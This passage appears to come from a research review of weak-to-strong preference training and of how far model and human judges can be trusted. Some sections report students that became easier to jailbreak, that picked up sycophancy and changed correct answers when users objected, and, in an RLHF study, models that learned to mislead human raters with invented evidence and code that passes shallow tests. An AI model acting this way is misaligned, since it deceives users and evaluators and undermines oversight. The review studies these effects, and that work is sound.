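
Without AlpacaEval 2, the student averaged 61.7 before training and the teacher 61.4. Training widened the student's lead to 4.7 points. The trained student therefore outscores its teacher on average with or without the model-judged benchmark.

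But the student had much of that lead before training. It was already ahead on PopQA, IFEval, BigBenchHard and DROP. On DROP, its lead grew from 29.7 points to 30.5.

The student started behind its teacher on the other seven tests and overtook it on only three: GSM8K, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. Its half-point lead on TruthfulQA could easily be chance, so GSM8K is the only test with checkable answers on which it convincingly overtook the teacher. It closed only about a third of the gap on MATH, almost caught up on MMLU, and still trailed by about 6 points on both programming tests.

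The Llama pair supports the weak-to-strong claim better, although it produced a smaller overall gain. Its teacher, Llama 3.2 3B, had a lower average than the student before training, 55.5 against 57.2. After training, the student was ahead on every test except IFEval. It overtook the teacher on TruthfulQA by 3.6 points and on MATH by 1.3, and increased its lead on GSM8K from 0.3 points to 5.8.

### Answer length and jailbreaks

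Longer answers probably can't explain all of the AlpacaEval 2 gain. The reported win rates are already corrected for length. Dubois and colleagues could still produce 12-point swings, but this student's gain was twice that. The preferred training answers were also shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777). These averages may be misleading, because Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. A few such answers could make the rejected ones longer on average even if the preferred answer was usually longer.

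Preference leakage is an unlikely explanation too. AlpacaEval's judge is a GPT-4 model, and the new training data contained no answers or labels from GPT-4. The Tülu 3 data did use GPT-4o, but the student trained on it had a lower win rate. The remaining explanations for the higher win rate are better answers, more attractive formatting or both, and the paper has no human ratings to help determine which.

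Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same Qwen answers led to a lower win rate (29.9%) than training on labels based on model size (36.1%). The researchers attribute this to length, since the student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer and the length correction penalized them. A new judge that favored longer answers, as GPT-4o did, could well reverse the order.

The student also became easier to jailbreak, that is, to talk into breaking its safety rules. Its average score on three tests of resistance to jailbreaking fell from 90.1 to 74.7, while its average on three tests of refusing plainly unsafe requests stayed at about 96. Geng and colleagues point out that the preferred teacher was easier to jailbreak than the rejected one, scoring 57.6 against 71.1, so the difference between them trained the student to be less resistant.

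That can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.2 3B resisted jailbreaks better than the 1B model (80.5 against 74.4), but the student trained to prefer the 3B model's answers still fell to 82.0. Training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered the score to 79.1. The three datasets used the same prompts, which the researchers suspect contributed to the drops.

### Learning to give in to users

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy, another unwanted trait, spreads through pairs of this kind (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer correctly, then objected to each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" A model's sycophancy rate was the share of answers it changed from right to wrong, averaged over 11 objections.

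Preference tuning raised the rate from 12% to 32% in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. Half of its preference data came from a judge's choices, and nearly all the rest preferred Qwen3-32B's answers to Qwen3-0.6B's. Training only on the data from this pair of models gave a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the preferences were reversed.

The larger Qwen model's sycophancy rate was 22.5 times the smaller one's. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so always preferring the larger model can select for sycophancy as well as for better answers.

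The training answers looked harmless. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples contained a user correcting a fact, and the assistant never wrongly gave in. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible made little difference.

Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the starting model in Geng and colleagues' study. Training on preference pairs from the same two Qwen3 models more than doubled its sycophancy rate, while the official Tülu 3 training had slightly lowered it. The preferred teacher was much larger than the student, so the size of the effect may be different with the 3B and 1.5B teachers. None of the eleven benchmarks measures sycophancy, so a student could score higher on all of them while becoming more likely to abandon a correct answer.

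### Later successes

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of answers from three families of weaker models. They trained a small set of extra weights on each family's pairs, then merged the three sets. The student's average score on four knowledge and mathematics tests with known answers rose by 6.8 points, compared with 4.7 points for the best single pair of teachers.

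They also trained models to answer questions by searching for information. Merging the weights from four pairs improved the average by 7.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the best single pair. Training the student to imitate the preferred answers of one teacher, Qwen3-4B, made it worse than it was before. Sun and colleagues found similar gains in Tülu3-8B, which matters because the random-reward experiments showed that gains in a Qwen model alone can be misleading.

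In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), Lee, Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to long mathematical reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer solutions from a 7B model to those from a 3B model, without checking any answers. It did about as well as when they trained it on right and wrong solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Training it to imitate the 7B model's solutions lowered its score.

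Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the theory. Lee and colleagues took solutions from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and varied whether the preferred and rejected solutions were correct. The student began at about 71.1% on mathematics and finished between 71.9% and 73.0% in every condition, even when it was trained to prefer wrong solutions to right ones. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But if training the student to prefer wrong solutions also helps, some of the gain may come from the training procedure rather than from any difference in quality between the solutions.

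### A replication that mostly failed

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had much less success with single pairs. They took a preference dataset with answers from many models and labels from a model judge, and replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. They trained six students on each version and tested them on seven benchmarks with known answers. The original data raised the students' scores by an average of 2.2 points. With the single pair, three students improved, three got worse, and the average change was −0.4 points.

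Four other pairs of teachers gave similar results. The researchers tested four students on all five pairs. Averaged across the pairs, the students gained 0.1 to 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 to 3.8 on the original data.

Curci and colleagues blame style. When the same model always writes the preferred answer, any habit that distinguishes it from the other model helps to identify that answer. If the larger model has the habit in a share *p<sub>c</sub>* of its answers and the smaller one in a share *p<sub>r</sub>*, guessing from the habit alone is right with probability

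$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses numbered lists in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the lists alone identify the preferred answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't weaken this clue. In a varied pool of models, one that often uses lists sometimes writes the rejected answer, so the clue is less reliable.

The training data did contain such clues. The preferred answer was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 pairs, typically by about 500 characters, compared with 55% of pairs in the original data. For one pair of models, a simple classifier that saw only formatting could tell preferred from rejected GSM8K answers almost perfectly. Students trained on single pairs also learned to distinguish preferred from rejected answers better than students trained on the original data, but did worse on the benchmarks, so they had probably learned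 style more than skill. Length can't be the only cause, since two OLMo pairs with almost no length difference also gave poor results.

These experiments don't refute the original result. Most of the preferred teachers were stronger than the students, whereas Geng and colleagues mainly used teachers about as strong as their students or weaker. Geng and colleagues had already found that training their 8B student to prefer a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model made it worse, perhaps because it learned to avoid answers better than its own. In their first experiments, Curci and colleagues tried only higher learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They later found that single-pair data needed lower ones, so the average of −0.4 may be too pessimistic.

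As a partial remedy, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by their benchmark scores instead of having a judge rate individual answers. This raised the average gain for three of four students, in the best case from 0.8 points to 2.0. Data built with a model judge still gave better results.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on OLMo-3-7B and its larger relatives, describes combining pairs chosen by a GPT judge with pairs based on model size. The two kinds of pairs improved different skills, and the mixture worked better than either alone. The developers also had to limit the length difference between the paired answers, because the unfiltered data favoured long ones. Geng and Lambert report that models sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen during development. The models also scored better on tests for made-up facts while seeming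 to the developers to make up more, apparently because of the length bias.

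## One method scored by GPT-4, GPT-5 and people

Geng and colleagues used only one judge for their student's AlpacaEval answers, but *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports three sets of scores for its students on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard: one from GPT-4, one from GPT-5, and one that includes some human evaluation. The gain barely changed with the judge, but correcting for answer length halved the main student's gain.

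The method, ConG, uses a model with 3 billion parameters to teach one with 7 or 8 billion. The main pair is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a second pair comes from the Llama 3 family.

### Answers drawn from what alignment changed

Training has four steps:

1. The small model writes five answers to each prompt in a public dataset, UltraFeedback. A reward model scores them, and DPO trains the small model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The researchers keep the versions from before and after this training, which they call alignment.
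2. A program combines the two versions to write a new answer to each prompt, favouring tokens that alignment made more likely.
3. The large model learns to imitate these answers.
4. The large model then writes its own answer to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the answer from step 2.

In step 2, which uses a technique called contrastive decoding, every candidate for the next token gets the score

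$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{(p_{\text{before}})^{1-\alpha}}$$

where the two probabilities come from the small model after and before alignment. With α = 1 the earlier version has no influence, and with α = 0 only the ratio between the two matters. The researchers used 0.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama. The program always takes the highest-scoring token, but considers only those at least a tenth as probable as the aligned model's first choice.

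Suppose alignment lowers token A's probability from 0.60 to 0.50 and raises token B's from 0.20 to 0.40. With α = 0.5, A scores 0.50/√0.60, or about 0.65, and B scores 0.40/√0.20, or about 0.89. The aligned model alone would most often write A, but the program writes B because alignment doubled its probability. A rare token that rose from 0.0005 to 0.03 would score about 1.34, higher than both, which is why the method needs the cut-off.

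Tao and Li used the same before-and-after ratio to label whole answers. Dividing by the earlier version's probability reduces the effect of tendencies that both versions share, much as Geng and colleagues' pairs cancel mistakes that both teachers make.

Step 4 treats the small model's contrastive answer as better than the large model's own. The paper argues that the large model can't imitate those answers perfectly, so its own will score lower on average. But that score is the small model's before-and-after ratio. If the large model writes a better answer that gets too low a ratio, step 4 trains the large model away from that answer.

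### The reward model behind the teacher

The paper presents weak-to-strong training as a way to do without human feedback and explicit reward models, but this is true only of the student's training. The teacher's training, in step 1, used the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the teacher.

This outside help raised the small Qwen model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.8% to 29.4%, close to the 32.3% of the larger model it was about to teach. The aligned teacher already led that student on raw win rate, 34.9% to 30.2%, and on Arena-Hard. The aligned Llama teacher led its student on every score. So although these teachers were smaller than their students, they were not weaker on most of GPT-4's scores.

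The Qwen student still surpassed its teacher, reaching 43.0% with length control and 51.9% without. The small teacher's contribution is harder to judge, because the rival methods for the large models all relied on a small teacher too. A 7B model aligned directly with ArmoRM would have been a useful comparison. In the closest experiment, a 7B model gained more from serving as its own teacher than from a 1.5B teacher.

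### The gain under each judge

The table shows how far ConG raised the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points.

| Judge | Length-controlled gain | Raw gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 | +21.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.6 | +21.3 |
| With 10% human evaluation | +10.3 | +20.8 |

GPT-5 was the harsher judge, giving the starting model a length-controlled win rate of 27.0% and the trained student 37.6%. The methods ranked in the same order, apart from small changes among the weakest on Arena-Hard. Under GPT-5, Tao and Li's method raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.1 points, and imitating the aligned teacher's ordinary answers raised it by 1.0. Three other methods left the student well below its starting score.

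Length control affects the scores far more than the choice between these judges does. The student's raw win rate was about 2 points below its length-controlled win rate before training and 9 points above it afterwards, which suggests that its answers had grown longer. The small model's answers were about the same length at every value of α, so the contrast itself doesn't seem to add length. The extra length could still come from the teacher's alignment or the student's training.

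One of the paper's examples shows why the raw and length-controlled gains are both hard to interpret. When asked what Kevlar is made of, the starting model wrote a 67-word paragraph that wrongly named hexamethylenediamine, an ingredient of nylon. The trained student named the right ingredient, para-phenylenediamine, in a numbered list of about 170 words. A judge could prefer the second answer for its chemistry, detail or layout.

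The effect of length control also varies with the student. The researchers repeated the experiment with teachers and students from different families, using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Teacher and student | AlpacaEval 2, raw gain | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled gain | Arena-Hard, raw gain | Arena-Hard, style-controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, Qwen 7B | +20.4 | +9.8 | +20.3 | +15.5 |
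| Qwen 3B, Llama 8B | +14.4 | +11.1 | +19.5 | +20.2 |

For the Qwen student, length control again removed half of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. For the Llama student, it removed less than a quarter, and style control on Arena-Hard removed none. Judging by these corrections, length and formatting explain much of the Qwen student's raw gain but little of the Llama student's.

### How independent the three sets of scores are

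GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from the same developer, so any bias that OpenAI's models share would affect both judges' scores. The judges may favor the reference answers because GPT-4 models wrote them, but this is a minor concern, as it was for the meta-rewarding results. A shared bias toward longer or more heavily formatted answers could inflate the gain under both judges. A judge from another developer would have been a better test.

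The human evaluation is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper gives little detail about the raters and doesn't explain what the 10% refers to. If people judged a tenth of the prompts and GPT-4 judged the rest, the human ratings could hardly have changed the result. Even if people had seen no gain, the raw gain would have fallen only from 21.7 points to about 19.5. If the scores instead cover only the tenth that people judged, they are based on about 80 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% would then be about 11 points either way, so a match to within a point would depend heavily on luck.

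The scores also fell almost uniformly when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge. The two starting models had eight scores between them, on two benchmarks with and without corrections, and all eight fell by 5.1 to 5.7 points. The ConG student's length-controlled score fell by 5.4 points from 43.0%, and a much weaker student's fell by 5.2 points from 17.8%.

The gap between two judges' scores would normally vary more from model to model. If the judges picked different winners on 20% of prompts, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.6 points over 805 prompts. AlpacaEval's use of probabilities reduces this noise, but a spread of a few tenths of a point is still surprisingly small. A harsher judge should also take fewer points from a model that rarely wins. The log-odds shift that moved the starting model from 32.3% to 27.0% would move the weaker student from 17.8% to about 14.4%, but its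 reported score is 12.6%. The verdicts on individual prompts might explain this pattern, which the averages can't. Until someone examines those verdicts, the three sets of scores shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

### A student that beat its teacher and got worse

That weaker student had only imitated answers the small Qwen model gave before alignment. It surpassed its teacher, with a length-controlled win rate of 17.8% to the teacher's 13.8%, but training had lowered its own rate from 32.3%.

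The loss was 14.4 points with GPT-5 as the judge, so the harm appears under both judges. The student's win over its teacher is less secure, since GPT-4 scored the student at 27.4% and the teacher at 30.5% on Arena-Hard with style control.

Plain imitation also lowered the scores of both the Qwen and Llama students on all seven tests with known answers. The table gives percent accuracy on two of them.

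| Student | Test | Before training | After plain imitation | After ConG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 80.4 | 75.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 71.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 75.3 | 71.1 | 75.7 |
| Llama3-8B | MMLU | 63.8 | 59.1 | 63.5 |

ConG changed none of the 14 scores by as much as a point. It avoided the damage that imitation did, but it produced no improvement in mathematics or academic knowledge comparable to its 10.7-point gain on AlpacaEval 2. That doesn't contradict the gain, but it means the evidence for ConG's improvement comes almost entirely from model judges.

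### Confident labels under a reward model and GPT-4

Few other papers on weak teachers report a second judge. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used reward models as their main judges and then GPT-4. They built on Tao and Li's method, in which a tiny model learns from some of the human labels and then labels the remaining pairs. Their addition is to give each pair a weight that depends on how sure the tiny model is:

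$$\text{weight} = 2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} - 0.5\right)$$

Here *d* is the difference between the scores the tiny model gives to the two answers. A difference of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.1, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.9. Pairs with similar scores therefore have little influence on the student, which makes sense because Tao and Li's small model disagreed with people mainly on pairs that were hard to judge.

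The researchers trained students on three datasets with DPO and two variants, IPO and rDPO. Each cell in the table gives the student's average win rate, first as judged by reward models and then by GPT-4.

| Student and training method | Original labels | Tao and Li's method | Weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 58.4 / 53.1 | 57.9 / 54.0 | 60.3 / 56.3 |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.3 / 55.1 | 57.9 / 49.0 | 61.5 / 57.6 |
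| OPT-13B, rDPO | 56.3 / 52.8 | 55.5 / 51.1 | 62.7 / 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 73.7 / 77.8 | 74.8 / 80.7 | 75.6 / 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 74.6 / 81.4 | 73.7 / 78.9 | 77.2 / 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rDPO | 73.5 / 77.8 | 74.6 / 82.0 | 77.3 / 84.4 |

Weighting by confidence came first in every row under both kinds of judge. Its average lead over the original labels was 3.3 points with the reward models and 4.3 with GPT-4. The winner was the same under both kinds of judge in 16 of the 18 comparisons behind these averages. Tao and Li's method roughly tied with the original labels under both, which fits the tie in their own experiment.

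In one of the three datasets, a version of UltraFeedback, the original labels came from GPT-4's ratings, though Afzali and colleagues call them human. If GPT-4 favours students trained on its own labels, the students in the first column should have had an advantage on that dataset. With GPT-4 as judge, the confidence-weighted students still beat them in five of six contests there, although the tiny teacher behind the confidence-weighted students had also learned from some of GPT-4's ratings.

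The claim that students improved on their starting models depends more on the judge. On HH-RLHF, the dataset Tao and Li used, all nine OPT-13B students beat their starting model according to the reward model, but seven of them lost more often than they won according to GPT-4. The student trained with IPO on Tao and Li's labels won 62.8% of comparisons under the reward model and 33.5% under GPT-4.

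However, the two judges may not have compared the students' answers with the same baseline. The paper says the GPT-4 test compared students with the starting model, but the prompt it prints for GPT-4 compares the student's answer with the preferred answer from the dataset. If GPT-4 saw that prompt, its scores show that most of these students wrote worse answers than the dataset's, but they don't show whether training made the students worse. The ranking of methods is still informative, because all the students were compared with the same baseline.

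The paper also tests whether the tiny teacher helps, in an experiment scored only by a reward model. Students taught through it beat students trained directly on the human-labelled portion, whatever the portion's size. With 20% of the human labels, the confidence-weighted student scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for a student trained directly on all of them. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 0.6-point lead is best treated as a tie.

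### Rankings that hold while single verdicts change

A ranking can stay the same under a new judge and still depend on how the researchers set up the rival methods. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* reports that its method, WSPO, raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 39.7% to 49.6% on Arena-Hard. In the ConG comparison, with GPT-5 as judge, WSPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 34.9% to 28.1%. The ConG researchers had replaced WSPO's outside training answers with the small model's own, and they acknowledge that this lowers WSPO's performance. A third judge would probably rank WSPO low too, but that wouldn't show how it performs with its intended data.

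*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) has no weak teacher, but it offers a better example of how to change the judge. It used GPT-5.4 to supply the training reward, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rescore the results. With Qwen models, its method stayed ahead of a rival method and the untrained model on every measure. With Llama models, the order changed in only one of eight win-rate comparisons, by 0.005. Neither new judge came from OpenAI, so a preference peculiar to OpenAI's models can't explain the ranking.

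Judges can agree about methods while disagreeing about individual answers. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) tested the two kinds of agreement separately, using judges from DeepSeek and OpenAI. Its conclusions about methods held up better than its verdicts on single answers, where close calls changed with the judge and even with the wording of the instructions. If two judges disagree on 30% of prompts, and each favours the student in half of those disagreements, they will still report the same win rate.

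## Human raters as judges

Model judges from different developers can still share a bias toward long or well-formatted answers, so human ratings seem the natural check on them. Few of the studies described so far use human ratings, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, whose scores are partly human, does not make clear what people judged. Two studies from 2024 give more detail about their raters.

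### A 70-billion-parameter student rated on 100 items per test

Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MACPO*, had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters teach Llama 2 70B. Teachers and student learn from each other:

1. The teachers learn from human-preferred answers to half of the training prompts, then answer the other half. The student starts by imitating one teacher's answers.
2. The researchers also train a badly behaved copy of each model.
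3. All three teachers answer each prompt, and the student keeps the answer it finds least surprising. DPO trains it to prefer that answer to one from its own badly behaved copy.
4. The teachers then train in the same way, with the student's answers as the preferred ones.

After three rounds of steps 3 and 4, GPT-4o and human raters compared the student with copies of the same 70B model trained by other methods. Each judged 100 items from each of three test sets. The table gives the share of comparisons the student won minus the share it lost, in percentage points, first according to GPT-4o and then the human raters.

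| Rival method | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD (no weak teacher) | 54 / 62 | 44 / 27 | 59 / 75 | 52.3 / 54.7 |
| Self-rewarding | 67 / 69 | 60 / 47 | 26 / 40 | 51.0 / 52.0 |
| Confidence loss | 84 / 88 | 73 / 55 | 73 / 89 | 76.7 / 77.3 |

Human raters confirmed every win, and their average gaps were within 2.3 points of GPT-4o's. The averages match this closely partly because larger differences happened to cancel out. In all three harmlessness comparisons, the human raters' gap was 13 to 18 points smaller than GPT-4o's, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it was 14 to 16 points larger. With 100 items, chance could explain any one of these differences, but the pattern is the same against all three rivals, so people and GPT-4o probably weighed safety differently.

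The raters had undergraduate degrees. The paper doesn't report how many there were, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which method had produced which answer. GPT-4o was given each pair in both orders, but the paper doesn't mention this precaution for the human raters.

The raters did not compare the student with its teachers or its starting model, so their verdicts support the ranking of methods but don't show whether the student surpassed its teachers. Scores from a reward model suggest that the student began behind them. On 100 helpfulness questions, its answers averaged 38.0, while the three teachers' answers averaged 42.3 to 42.9. The student later reached 69.8 on the helpfulness test, but the teachers also improved enough to outscore the 70B students trained by rival methods. The 77-point win over the confidence loss is also less impressive than it looks, because Burns and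 colleagues designed that method for choosing between labels, and Lyu and colleagues adapted it to written answers by mixing the teacher's and the student's answers into one training set.

Length could have swayed both judges. When asked whether Bali is an interesting place to visit, the student wrote about 115 words on beaches, temples and food, while the model trained with the confidence loss wrote about 45. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail when judging helpfulness, and none of the scores are corrected for length.

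### Raters who saw GPT-4's verdict first

In *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small model rewrites another model's answers to make them more helpful and less harmful, and larger models then learn from the rewritten answers. In comparisons with its starting model, a 70B student taught with a 13B rewriter had a net gain (wins minus losses) of 61.6 points on harmlessness and 8.2 on helpfulness. A 13B student trained by DPO on a 7B rewriter's answers gained 68.4 points on harmlessness but lost 9.6 on helpfulness. Ji and colleagues explain that such students tend to give cautious, less informative answers.

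The human evaluation used 28 full-time crowdworkers experienced in labelling text. GPT-4 first judged each pair and wrote out its reasoning, and the workers then checked its verdict. Quality inspectors spot-checked the results. On samples of 100 to 500 items, agreement was 85% between the inspectors and the research team, 82% between the inspectors and the crowdworkers, and 80% between the crowdworkers and the research team.

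Those figures would mean more if the people had judged the answers before seeing GPT-4's opinion. Suppose that two raters working alone would agree with each other, and with GPT-4, on 65% of pairs. If each of them simply accepts GPT-4's verdict half the time, their agreement with each other becomes

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.65 \approx 0.74$$

and their agreement with GPT-4 rises to about 83%. Nobody has judged any better. The paper gives no separate human scores, so it can't show whether unprompted raters would have seen gains of the same size.

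Independent raters would have been especially useful here because the judge was linked to the teacher. The rewriters learned partly from corrections written by GPT-4, which then judged the students. Li and colleagues found that preference leakage can persist through an intermediate teacher of this kind. A person who starts from GPT-4's reasoning would have trouble noticing this leakage.

### How much people disagree

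Agreement of 80% or more is high for open-ended answers. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence in conversation, three raters chose the same winner in 57.6% of cases on average. Their kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23, so they agreed little more than they would by chance. The two raters who differed most in age, sex and mental-health history had the lowest kappa, but three raters are too few to show that these differences were the reason. Awuni and colleagues' annotators judged more general answers and agreed on about two-thirds of pairs.

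Random disagreement among raters pulls a win rate towards 50%. If a student's answer is better on 80% of prompts and each rater recognizes the better answer 75% of the time, the measured win rate is only 65%. If people give a student a smaller margin than a model judge does, the reason may therefore be noisier ratings and not a fairer standard. In Lyu and colleagues' study, people gave the student 91 wins and 3 losses against the confidence loss on helpfulness. Noise can't have produced a result that lopsided, but a preference shared by the raters could have.

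Human choices can also fail as an answer key. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used labels from HH-RLHF in one of its tests. The weak teacher scored 48.8%, the student 50.2% and the ceiling 50.8%, where guessing would score about 50%. These scores give a PGR of 70%, although none of the three models had learned anything useful. The labels aren't pure noise, since Tao and Li's tiny model predicted them better than chance.

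### Confident answers and the errors they hide

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT, the teacher, was the stronger model, so the study is evidence about human judges but not about weak teachers.

About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated around 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so the imitator didn't necessarily win more often than it lost. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, imitation training lowered the 13B model's score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on academic knowledge and programming didn't improve either.

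The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. According to GPT-4, 57% of the model's answers had an authoritative tone before training and 98% did after. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the trained model did so 81% of the time, up from 13%. In one example, when a user asked how two machine-learning algorithms differ, the imitator copied ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

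The crowd was right to see some improvement, because the untrained models often failed to follow instructions at all. The crowd also judged different prompts from those in the factual test, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But GPT-4, as a second judge of the same answers, showed the same trends as the crowd, and anyone who took that agreement as confirmation would have concluded that the imitators had nearly caught up with ChatGPT.

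In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone directly. They told five models to answer cautiously or assertively, had crowdworkers mark factual errors, and then checked a subset of the answers themselves as experts. The table leaves out refusals.

| Requested tone | Answers with factual errors, according to the crowd | According to the experts |
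|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the experts found the most. The experts' percentages come from only about 50 or 60 answers per tone, too few to establish that assertive answers contain more errors than cautious ones. The experts also knew what the study was testing. But neither problem easily explains the 22-point gap between crowd and experts on the assertive answers.

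Agreement between raters does little to rule out shared mistakes, because people who all overlook the same error agree with one another. In an earlier part of the study, the crowdworkers agreed fairly well on factual errors, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When a separate group scored overall quality, factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did. Assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, although good answers may also sound more assured.

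### When training rewards approval

A student that learns from a reward model fitted to human choices may learn whatever persuades people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects human judges. They trained small models by reinforcement learning and compared how well raters judged each model's answers before and after training. (The two Wen papers described earlier are later work by other teams.)

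For question answering, 35 people recruited through a freelancing website had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, with the model arguing for one of them. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

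| What training rewarded | Change in approval, points | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering: a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on such arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Question answering: a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

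The models' answers were correct barely more often than before. In the first row, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

The table also shows roughly where the extra approval went. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, the increase in wrongly accepted answers, as a share of all answers, would be

$$\frac{\text{change in approval} + \text{change in error rate}}{2}$$

For programming, this accounts for about 14.4 points, which is all of the extra approval. For the Chatbot Arena reward, it accounts for 8.4 of the 9.4 points. In the remaining case, raters accepted about 11 points more wrong answers and rejected about 5 points more right ones.

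The trained models had become harder to check. They quoted or invented evidence that looked convincing, kept their arguments consistent, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a person was likely to try. Lack of effort by the raters doesn't explain the result, because the question-answering raters used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

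The researchers built the programming reward to imitate how their raters checked programs. The other two rewards came from real human judgments, including votes from Chatbot Arena, a common standard for chat models. If a weak teacher's labels reflect the same human preferences, asking people to judge the student may test how well it learned to please people.

### Doctors' preferences and their own safety ratings

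Expert raters should be harder to mislead. *Preferred, Not Safer*, a medical study by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), analysed 26,804 blind comparisons by more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries. The clinicians chose between answers from 13 models and also scored answers on qualities including accuracy and harmlessness, using a scale from −2 to +2 with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures.

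GPT-OSS 120B ranked first by preference, but clinicians marked 18.0% of its answers as failures on harmlessness, compared with 5.0% for DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third. The models didn't all receive the same questions, so some of that gap may be because GPT-OSS 120B received harder ones.

A subset of 5,168 comparisons avoids the problem, because the same clinician chose between two answers and scored both. The preferred answer scored no higher than the other on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons and no higher on accuracy in 39.0%. Most of these were ties, since the preferred answer scored lower on harmlessness in only 4.0% of comparisons and on accuracy in 2.1%. When clinicians scored the two answers differently on harmlessness, they preferred the higher-scoring one about 93% of the time. The paper's title overstates the conflict, at least within individual comparisons.

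Still, safety can't explain the clinicians' preferences in the many pairs they scored as equally safe. A model using only length, clarity and completeness predicted their choices slightly better than one using only accuracy and harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but completeness is more than that, since leaving out a warning sign can harm a patient. The preferred answers were also systematically longer, and clinicians marked about half of the longer answers as inaccurate, compared with about a quarter of the shorter ones. Harder cases may call for longer answers, so length needn't have caused the errors.

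Having the same person rate both preference and safety probably makes the two look more closely linked than they are, because someone who likes an answer may score it generously on everything. Hosking and colleagues saw a flaw have the reverse effect, with crowdworkers reporting more factual errors in answers whose only fault was that they belonged to a different question.

### Whether experts, time and specific questions help

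A defender of human evaluation could reply that most of these raters were hurried, unqualified or answering a vague question. Good evidence supports part of this. In Hosking and colleagues' study, experts found factual errors nearly five times as often as crowdworkers did in answers with no requested tone.

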